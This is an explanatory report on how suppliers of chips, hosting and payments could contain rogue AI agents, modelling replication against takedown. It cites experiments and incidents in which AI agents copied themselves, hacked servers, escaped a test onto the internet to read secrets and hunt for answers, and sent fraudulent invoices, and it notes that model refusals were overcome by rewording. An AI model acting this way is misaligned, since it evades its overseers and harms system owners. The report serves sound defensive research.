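# Denying compute, hosting and payments to rogue AI agents

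## Rogue agents and the services they run on

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. It still runs on physical machines that somebody owns, and it usually needs an internet connection and money. Other people supply most of these resources and can stop supplying them. Cloud companies, banks and sellers of domain names already cut off fraudsters, spammers and the operators of malicious software, under contracts and laws that mostly predate AI agents. A takedown is the removal of an account, server, domain or other resource by whoever controls it, voluntarily or under order. The same firms could order or carry out takedowns against a customer that turns out to be a rogue agent.

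Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) splits such an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. A program called the harness turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. Further software, called the scaffold, provides tools and a memory. The agent repeats a loop of planning, acting and observing until it finishes or something interrupts it. The parts can run on different machines, with the harness on an ordinary laptop and the model in a data centre on another continent, but the loop stops if either the harness or the model becomes unavailable.

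### What makes an agent rogue

Writers on AI risk use the word "rogue" in several senses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defined a potentially rogue AI as one that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines the related term "loss of control" as a failure of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

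A definition based only on control is wider. It counts an agent that earns a few dollars a day from harmless blog posts as rogue if nobody answerable for the agent controls it. This definition is also easier to apply for the people who would have to act on it. A hosting company can try to find out whether a responsible customer stands behind an account, but its abuse staff could not judge whether a program endangers humanity.

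Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures the real issues. That criticism is fair when headlines suggest a rebellion, but it has less force against a definition that leaves out motive, because an agent can end up uncontrolled through a software fault or a forgotten server as well as through something like a plan.

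The definition excludes the large group of agents that people direct for malicious purposes. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) separates this malicious use, in which the system is a person's tool, from loss of control. A fraudster who supervises a hundred agents every day is not running rogue agents in this sense, and police have a suspect to look for.

### Three cases

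In the simplest case, an agent still runs on its developer's or user's account, but they no longer control it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this possibility inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

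Part of the worry has since proved justified. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two leading models tried to trick real people into inserting malware into a software project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

A different problem arises when a copy of a model runs somewhere its developer has no access to. The copy may come from an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download and run. According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, nobody can contain such a model once its developer has released it. Others can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible. Alternatively,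 a person or an agent may steal the parameter files from the developer's servers. The developer would have no more control over a stolen copy than over a released one, although far fewer people would have the files and none would hold them lawfully.

A person may also launch an agent on purpose and leave it to run unattended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points to ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but the worry is that one person with a more capable model could succeed. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect people to launch such agents without malice too, some for profit and others as open-ended experiments in the spirit of early Bitcoin. They call this "launch-and-detach", meaning that the agent pays its own costs and keeps running after the person who launched it loses interest or disappears. The agent is an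 ordinary tool while that person still steers it, and becomes rogue once nobody does.

These cases overlap, since a person can launch an open-weight model and walk away. They also differ in how much has happened so far. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that there were no confirmed real-world incidents to test their methods against. By October, the researcher Oliver Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that two kinds of rogue activity had occurred, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment. He still classed full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

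### What a running agent consumes

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model service | The model's developer, or a company reselling access | The developer or reseller, by revoking the account |
| Its own copy of a model's weights | Download sites, or anyone who holds the files | A download site can delete its copy; nobody can recall the others |
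| AI chips | Cloud companies, smaller rental firms, private owners | Whoever owns the chips, by ending the rental or switching them off |
| A host (a server with storage) | Cloud and hosting companies | The hosting company, or the data centre that houses its machines |
| A network connection and address | The host or an internet service provider | That provider, by disconnecting the machine |
| A domain name (only sometimes) | A registrar, which sells names from a registry's list | The registrar or the registry, by suspending the name |
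| Money | Banks, card networks, stablecoin issuers, customers paying in other cryptocurrencies | A bank or issuer, by freezing the balance; for a currency without an issuer, only the exchanges and merchants that decline it |

Courts and police stand behind many of these suppliers and can sometimes compel them.

Chips are the hardest thing for a rogue agent to do without. A security director told Bollinger and colleagues in an interview that a frontier-capable model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, and that some designs need seventy-two or more. Few companies rent out such clusters, so renting them is a chokepoint, meaning a service that many depend on but few supply, which lets the suppliers cut a user off.

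It is less clear how long this will hold. In the first half of 2026, another interviewee dismissed models that run on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart", but small models improve quickly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a fairly small open-weight model copied itself across four machines on three continents. The chokepoint therefore restricts the most capable agents much more than less capable ones.

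Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Qu and colleagues list the costs that an agent's income would have to cover: model use, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce more than five million tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one), costing about $75 in model use. Qu and colleagues cite a cheaper model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $24 a day.

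They also cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. That would have paid for a week on the cheaper model, with about $30 left for everything else, but for less than three days at the higher price. An agent with margins that thin could not absorb many frozen balances or lost servers. An agent that steals its computing power does not have this expense.

A payment rail is a system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers keep in common). On card networks and bank transfer systems, suppliers generally know who their customers are. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a supplier verifies who a customer is before or while serving them. Banks carry out strict checks, while a hosting firm may ask for little beyond a working payment card. Even requiring a card helps, according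 to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), because authenticated payment ties a user to an identity, and services that fear losing business over abuse have a reason to require it. An agent has no legal identity of its own, so it can pass such checks only in somebody else's name.

This is why cryptocurrency comes up so often in writing about rogue agents. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. But a stablecoin, a crypto token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, is usually issued by one company, which can freeze the stablecoins held in a given wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer, so no one can freeze it this way.

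Two organizations can disable a domain name. The registrar sells the name, and the registry runs the list of all names under an ending such as .com. Disabling the name doesn't stop the server behind it, and people can still reach that server by its numerical address. Many agents would need no domain at all, since they contact other services and don't need anyone to find them.

Tor and smart contracts can make services harder to shut down. Tor is a network that relays traffic through a series of machines to conceal where it comes from, and it can also hide a server's location. A hidden server still has a host who could switch it off, if anyone could identify the host. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. Some are immutable, so nobody, not even the author, can change or delete them, and a court would have no supplier to order to remove them. Such a contract can hold funds and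 follow fixed rules, but it can't replace the chips that a language model needs.

### Who can end each case

A developer can stop an agent running on the developer's account by revoking the secret key that the agent's harness sends to the model service with every request. The next request then fails, the harness receives no plan, and the loop stops. This works wherever the harness is running, and also if the agent has been using a key stolen from another customer. Qu and colleagues call termination "trivial" as long as a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment.

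The hard part is noticing the misuse. OpenAI revoked credentials when it found that its agents had turned an internal software store into a message board, but according to the security firm CovertSwarm, it found out only after the agents had overloaded the store.

The developer can't cut off a copy that runs on its own weights, because the copy sends the developer no requests and there is no key to revoke. If the copy runs on a rented server, the hosting company can shut it down, but only if somebody tells the company which server to look at. If it runs on hardware that its operator owns, Bollinger and colleagues note, there is no billing relationship and no third party that can see what the agent is doing. The remaining points of control are the internet connection, any payments that pass through a regulated firm, and the physical machine, which police can seize if they can find it and have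 jurisdiction.

Whoever deliberately launched an agent may refuse to stop it, may be impossible to identify, or may have kept no means of stopping it. If the agent relies on a commercial model, the model's developer can cut off its access, but the agent's harness may be able to switch to another model, and the agent would keep its server and funds. Shutting it down permanently therefore falls to outside suppliers, most of whom don't know the agent exists and see only a paying account.

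### Keeping agents few, or removing them

Measures based on existing legal and commercial powers can keep rogue agents few and small and still fail to remove them altogether. Suppose that the suppliers of 95 per cent of the world's rentable chips refused to serve any rogue agent, and enforced the refusal well. The agents would have to compete for the remaining chips, and the largest models might have nowhere to run. This would greatly limit the scale of rogue agents but would not eliminate them, because one surviving copy on one tolerant host could spread again whenever conditions improved.

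The meaning of removal depends on whether the agent's model is open-weight or stolen. Thousands of people lawfully hold the files of a popular open-weight model, and no takedown will change that. For such a model, removal can mean at most that no copy is running as a rogue agent, and someone has to keep it that way. Recovering or destroying every copy of a stolen model is at least conceivable, though a single overlooked hard drive would undo the work.

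Qu and colleagues doubt that removal is possible. They write that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and pay from its own wallet. They reason from what is technically feasible and give no example of an agent that survived a concerted effort to cut it off. They also say that fully self-sufficient agents did not yet exist when they wrote. Still, their logic is hard to fault as far as it goes, because removing an agent requires every supplier to cut it off.

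The value of limiting scale then depends on how dangerous a few agents with little hardware would be. If harm grows roughly with the number of copies and the chips behind them, halving both would prevent much of it. Qu and colleagues warn against relying on this, since botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also began as a fringe phenomenon and had lasting effects. *Superintelligence Strategy* goes further, arguing that there may be no way to regain control after the release of even one powerful system, in which case keeping the numbers down would help little. The answer depends on the capabilities of future models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities would scale to a loss of control. Delay makes either aim harder to achieve. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI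 system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

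## How fast copies must be removed for an agent to die out

If an agent can copy itself, shutting down one copy settles little. What matters is whether suppliers remove copies faster than the agent makes them, and whether the agent can pay for the ones it has. Qu and colleagues turn these into two conditions that an agent must meet to persist. The money condition compares expected revenue with operating cost over a period such as a day or a week:

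expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

The speed condition is a race:

rate of new working copies > rate of takedown

Qu and colleagues use these conditions to sort agents into four levels. A level 1 agent is a tool whose human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, so withdrawing either stops it. A level 2 agent holds its own funds and breaks even but still depends on one host, or on one account tied to an identity. Shutting down that host stops the agent no matter how much money it has.

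A level 3 agent gets around this by renting new servers, moving its keys and memory there, and treating every machine as disposable. Its weak point is that it dies out if its copies are taken down faster than it can make new ones. A level 4 agent can also change its tools and tactics when platforms change their rules. Qu and colleagues name no single weak point at this level, but they acknowledge elsewhere that reliable self-modification is an open problem, since an agent that updates itself can break things that used to work.

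### The race in numbers

The replication rate λ is the average number of new working copies each running copy makes per day. The removal rate μ is the chance per day that somebody finds a running copy and shuts it down, so the average copy lasts 1/μ days. These two rates define a birth–death process, a standard model for small populations. Over t days, the expected number of copies changes by a factor of e^((λ−μ)t).

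Chance matters a great deal while there are few copies. Let q be the probability that the line descended from one copy eventually dies out. The first event in that copy's life is either its removal, with probability μ/(λ+μ), or a replication, with probability λ/(λ+μ). After a replication there are two lines, and both have to die out. So:

q = μ/(λ+μ) + [λ/(λ+μ)] × q²

The solutions are 1 and μ/λ, and the smaller is the probability that a line starting from one copy dies out. If λ ≤ μ, the line dies out for certain. Otherwise, a line that now has n copies dies out with probability (μ/λ)^n.

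Suppose each copy produces a new one every four days on average, so λ = 0.25 per day. The agent is then certain to die out only if the average copy lasts four days or less, because copies that last longer would leave more than one successor each on average.

If copies last two days on average, each makes an average of half a new copy, and the number of copies halves about every 2.8 days. A thousand copies would have an even chance of all being gone after about 26 days. If copies last eight days on average, each makes an average of two new copies, and the number doubles about every 5.5 days. A single copy would still have a 50 per cent chance of dying out by luck, but for ten copies the chance is about one in a thousand, which is a strong argument for acting in the first days.

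A removal rate just above the threshold eliminates an agent slowly. If copies last 3.5 days on average, the agent is still certain to die out eventually, but starting from a thousand copies, it would take nearly five months to reach a 50% chance of having done so.

Suppliers can also slow the rate at which the agent makes new copies. In the eight-day case, refusing half of the agent's attempts to open new accounts would lower λ to 0.125, which has the same effect on the threshold as cutting the average lifetime to four days.

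### Coordinated sweeps

Police and companies can also act together on a chosen day. Suppose that a sweep removes a share s of all copies every T days, on top of everyday removals. The copies multiply by e^((λ−μ)T) between sweeps, so growth stops if:

(1−s) × e^((λ−μ)T) < 1

In the eight-day case, weekly sweeps must remove about 58 per cent of copies, fortnightly sweeps about 83 per cent and monthly sweeps nearly 98 per cent. Two weekly sweeps at 58 per cent leave the same share of copies as one fortnightly sweep at 83 per cent, but they are easier to carry out because nobody has to find the best-hidden copies in one go. Without suppliers' everyday removals between sweeps, a fortnightly sweep would have to remove 97 per cent.

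Removing these shares of copies only keeps the total constant. If sweeps every two weeks caught 95 per cent of copies, it would still take six sweeps, or twelve weeks, to reduce a thousand copies to an expected number below one.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formulas assume that copies are independent, that both rates stay constant, and that the agent never runs out of hosts. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some make the agent look easier to eliminate than it is, while others make it look harder.

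Copies of one agent probably share resources. If they all use the same stolen key or wallet, whoever revokes the key or freezes the wallet can stop many of them at once, so the agent would die out more easily than the formula suggests. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to use a wallet shared with their developer, either as their only wallet or alongside a private one, because that is how the developer profits.

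The removal rate per copy may fall as the number of copies grows. Suppose that all the abuse teams together can remove at most 50 copies a day. At λ = 0.25, 200 copies produce 50 new ones a day. Once there are more than 200, new copies appear faster than the teams can remove them, even if they handle every case perfectly.

The model also gives every copy the same removal rate, which hides the worst case for the enforcer. Suppose that nine in ten new copies land on hosts that remove them after two days on average, while one in ten lands on a host that never removes anything. With λ still at 0.25, the line grows by about 4.3 per cent a day and doubles roughly every 16 days. Nearly three-fifths of the copies end up on the hosts that never remove them. Even instant removal on all other hosts would only lengthen the doubling time to about 28 days. The industry-wide average removal rate can therefore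 look adequate while the agent survives on the hosts that don't act.

A shortage of hosts helps the enforcer by limiting the agent's spread, but it may not eliminate the agent. If the agent can use only a fixed number of machines, then as it grows, more of its attempts to spread reach machines it already occupies. In the eight-day case, growth stops once the agent holds half the machines. It stays near that level unless the owners repair each cleaned machine so that the agent can't return.

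### Replication in experiments

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by the research organisation Palisade in May 2026, reports the most direct test of how large λ could be in practice. Earlier work, such as the RepliBench tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, had scored the component skills separately. In Palisade's test, each agent had to do the whole job, breaking into a designated server and setting up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

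| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
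| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and can't reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT scores therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, not self-replication. Success rates rose steeply between releases, from 6 to 81 per cent for Claude Opus in nine months, and newer models have come out since. The refusals offer little protection, because Palisade found that rewording the task could overcome them.

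If each copy made only one attempt to replicate, it would leave fewer than one successor on average at any of these success rates, and the line would die out. At a 33 per cent success rate, a copy has to survive long enough to make about three attempts just to replace itself.

Each replication, however, took only 30 to 60 minutes. In the test across three continents, Qwen3.6-27B made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine without human help. If a copy could keep up this pace all day, it would produce more than twenty others, faster than any abuse desk could remove them.

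But Palisade chose the targets, gave the agents the address and told them to attack. Each server was undefended, had a single, easy flaw and exposed its login details. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs as the likely main bottleneck outside the laboratory, and the experiment did not test that step. A realistic λ could be a tiny fraction of twenty a day and still be enough to keep the agent from dying out. Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If the average copy lasted that long, it would need to produce only one successor every ten days to keep the number of copies steady.

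In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into a network of 33 isolated virtual machines in 15 week-long runs. The agent used an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. It spread to 20.4 machines on average, with up to seven generations of copies. Going from one copy to about 21 in a week implies an average growth rate of roughly 0.44 a day. To make the agent die out, defenders would have to keep the average lifetime of a copy below about 2.3 days.

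That estimate is rough. Guan and colleagues planted at least one exploitable flaw on every machine and ran no active defences, so a real network would probably slow the agent down. They also report that surviving copies can retake machines that defenders have cleaned, although nobody cleaned any machines in these runs. Copies on machines without a GPU relied on copies with one to do their reasoning, so losing every GPU machine would leave the rest unable to plan.

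In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware, such as internet-connected ovens and television boxes. They expect a replicator on such devices to double every few days, about the rate that λ = 0.25 gives without removal. In their test on eight simulated Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would overcome this problem by the end of 2026.

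Critics of Zhou and Freeman's test raise fair objections to what it measured. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers told the programs to spread and left the target devices without a password, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. This matters more for the race between copying and removal. The controlling model, GLM-5.2, was installing a much smaller one, and if the smaller model cannot install further copies, the replication rate falls sharply after one generation. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound and say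 they don't yet have a full rogue replicator.

Another of their results undermines the assumption of constant rates. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Inherited changes to the model itself could have a similar effect. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can in principle replicate, evolve and improve through selection. Takedowns would then select for the copies that last longest, since those leave the most successors. Hintze also found that selection lowers mutation rates, and that a language model can lower its own to zero, which may limit its evolution.

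### Paying for the copies

An agent that rents its hardware must also meet the money condition. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's test needs two H100s, a common type of data-centre GPU, which together rent for $5–8 an hour, or $120–192 a day for one copy before other expenses. The smaller Qwen models need one older GPU at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day.

If freezes take a share f of an agent's revenue, the agent must earn its costs divided by (1−f) to break even. An agent that loses half its revenue must earn twice its costs, or $240–384 a day for the two H100s, and one that loses 90 per cent must earn ten times its costs.

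Lost revenue also slows replication, because each rented copy costs money to start. Suppose each copy of a hypothetical agent earns $200 a day, costs $150 a day to run, and costs $200 to start. The daily surplus of $50 pays for one new copy every four days, so λ is 0.25. If copies last five days on average, each leaves an average of 1.25 successors and the population grows. If freezes take a tenth of the revenue, the surplus falls to $30 and λ to 0.15. Each copy then leaves an average of only 0.75 successors, and the population dies out.

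Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can earn this much, citing a 2025 test in which agents completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. In more recent tests, newer models given real money and a business to run have done poorly. In July 2026, an agent took over a small app business for 24 hours, brought in no new revenue and lost $447, according to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*.

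The same group then gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models cost about $2,800, or about $133 a day for each agent. Most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time.

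Ordinary suppliers hindered one agent without knowing what they were dealing with. The agent sent so much unsolicited email that it hit one provider's limit, and then a second provider blocked its account. It switched to the payment company Stripe and sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs halted the run and voided the invoices, so nobody knows how many people would have paid.

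The strongest models available in late 2026 did somewhat better. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 in starting capital per business (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The 15 businesses made 12 sales in total, and all of them lost money, between $18 and $503. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but did best because it spent little.

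Three days is a short time for any new business to make a profit. Another agent, given $100 and sixty days, had still earned nothing after two weeks, according to Tally's public log, *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026). The rules of the Andon Labs test also banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, which a rogue agent could ignore. So the evidence against self-funding is fairly good for honest work over a few days, but much weaker for fraud or for an agent that has had time to find one profitable niche. Qu and colleagues argue that such a niche would be enough, since an agent can survive on intermittent profits.

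An agent could also survive on a windfall. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which a BBC headline described as a crypto millionaire. They add that most agents of this kind depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and that a change in platform rules can cut off this income. But a reserve of $100,000 would rent two H100s for 17 to 27 months without any income, and during that time only freezing the agent's funds or taking it down could stop it.

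Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost of each additional infected machine at zero, so freezing money would not slow an agent that spreads on stolen computing power. But cheap hijacked devices provide little computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimated that two million of them could run about 133,000 copies of a small model, with a combined output of roughly 40 H100s, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Renting that much capacity would cost $2,400 to $3,840 a day at Palisade's prices.

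## Recognising an account run by a rogue agent

A copy's lifetime includes the time before anyone notices it. If the limit is an average of four days, a supplier that takes three and a half days to notice a suspicious account has twelve hours left to investigate it and shut it down. A supplier that notices within an hour has time for a few days of legal review.

The supplier sees only an account, a payment and some traffic. The customer could be a rogue agent, an agent that someone has authorised to buy services, or a criminal, who may use agents too. The supplier doesn't always need to know which, since a hosting company can suspend a server that is attacking other machines no matter who runs it. Knowing matters more when the customer pays the bills and does no visible harm. It also matters after a suspension, because a rogue agent may have other copies running elsewhere.

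### What suppliers can observe

Abuse reports from victims and other companies are good evidence of harm but poor evidence of who caused it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation. The gym would have seen what looked like an attack, but the agent had an owner who could have stopped it. Abuse reports would also miss a rogue agent that funds itself by writing harmless blog posts, because nobody would have a reason to complain.

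A complaint to one company also tends not to reach others. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a service can revoke a misbehaving agent's access key and block its network address, but the agent can then move to other services, which cannot recognise it by that key.

In automated provisioning, a program opens accounts and rents servers without a person at the keyboard. Businesses have long managed servers this way, and authorised agents now do it too, so automation alone is weak evidence of a rogue agent. Dozens of new accounts with identical set-ups would stand out more, but a spammer could create them as well as a replicating agent.

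Billing records are most useful for linking accounts. If several copies pay from one card or wallet, a provider that confirms one case can use the payment details to find the rest. A sudden jump in GPU spending is harder to interpret, since a start-up with a new product looks much the same. An agent on a hijacked server gets no bill, although the server's owner may notice a larger one.

Network traffic can reveal that an agent is present, but not whether anyone is in charge of it. A server that contacts a commercial model service every few seconds probably hosts an agent's harness. An agent running on its own copy of the model weights doesn't make these calls. Filters that flag traffic to disreputable sites can also fail. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents sent their commands through ordinary public websites, which, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical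 timeline of the intrusion*, have excellent reputations and set off no alarm.

The developer of a hosted model can see far more than any other supplier, including the agent's instructions, its actions and often its written reasoning, so it can judge what the agent is trying to do. It also knows which customer's key the agent is using and which network address the requests come from, and it can warn the host. If the agent runs on an open-weight or stolen model, no supplier can see all of this.

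Rogue agents are likely to be rare among a supplier's customers, so all of these signals are less useful than they sound. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a rogue agent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 1,100 innocent accounts for each rogue agent it found. Requiring a second, independent signal of the same quality would reduce this to about twelve, but the supplier would then miss 19 per cent of the rogue agents instead of 10 per cent.

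### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran only on their developer's machines, so they should have been easy to detect. OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. It had switched off their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet through an internal store of software packages and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

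OpenAI had two clear warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the scan to the test and found that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The alerts had worked, but people made the wrong decisions about how to respond. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance.

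The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July and ran their own commands there that afternoon. Their last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first extraction, once Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

Reports differ on when Hugging Face noticed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery to a language model that sorts security alerts and to the links between several alerts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection within the first half-day. But noze, summarising Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that several security tools produced alerts and nobody pieced them together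 while the attack was under way. On either account, useful alerts existed well before the connection was cut. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. That protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

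OpenAI received a new alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about unusual activity by internal accounts. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI identified the culprit partly by luck. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already done so because its intruder had used them. Both companies had also found the same outside account, which the agents had used to store files.

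Nearly twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's first move to stop them. These agents did not need to copy themselves to survive, but an agent that copied itself every four days would make about three copies in that time.

OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning more widely, and reports that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote explicitly about cheating, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which deals more directly with the mistake of 27 June.

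The case also shows that an account holder's identity can be misleading. The agents launched part of the attack from a server that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal and left open to the internet. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had set up the server, and Hugging Face corrected its description of this on 30 July. Even a perfect check on Modal's customer would have identified someone who had not launched the attack.

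Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

It took nine days to trace the break-in to OpenAI, even though both companies were willing to talk to each other. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how a government would act without knowing the source of an incident. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025. About fifty people in all played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the president.

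In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories for unknown reasons.

Players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have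 been damaging.

The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, which systems they could shut down individually, and what damage the shutdowns would do. Once they knew agents were responsible, they asked what the agents wanted and how to communicate with them. They recognised that the government could see little of this itself and would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

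The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A hosting company applies the same logic on a smaller scale when it suspends an attacking server. But isolating a whole data centre also cuts off its innocent customers, which is one reason the players wanted more selective ways to shut systems down.

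The exercise is better evidence of what decision-makers would want than of what would work. About two-thirds of the players were analysts, and the rest were current or former officials. The organisers told the players who the culprit was in the second turn, so nobody had to work out how to identify a rogue agent. In the real case, identifying the agent depended on two companies comparing stolen credentials.

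### Identifiers and registries for agents

Several proposals would make identification easier by having agents carry an identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed an early version, which would mark some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, to show that an agent was involved and possibly which one. Chan and colleagues developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems*. Their ID contains a unique string for one running instance of an AI system and information such as its past incidents and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created.

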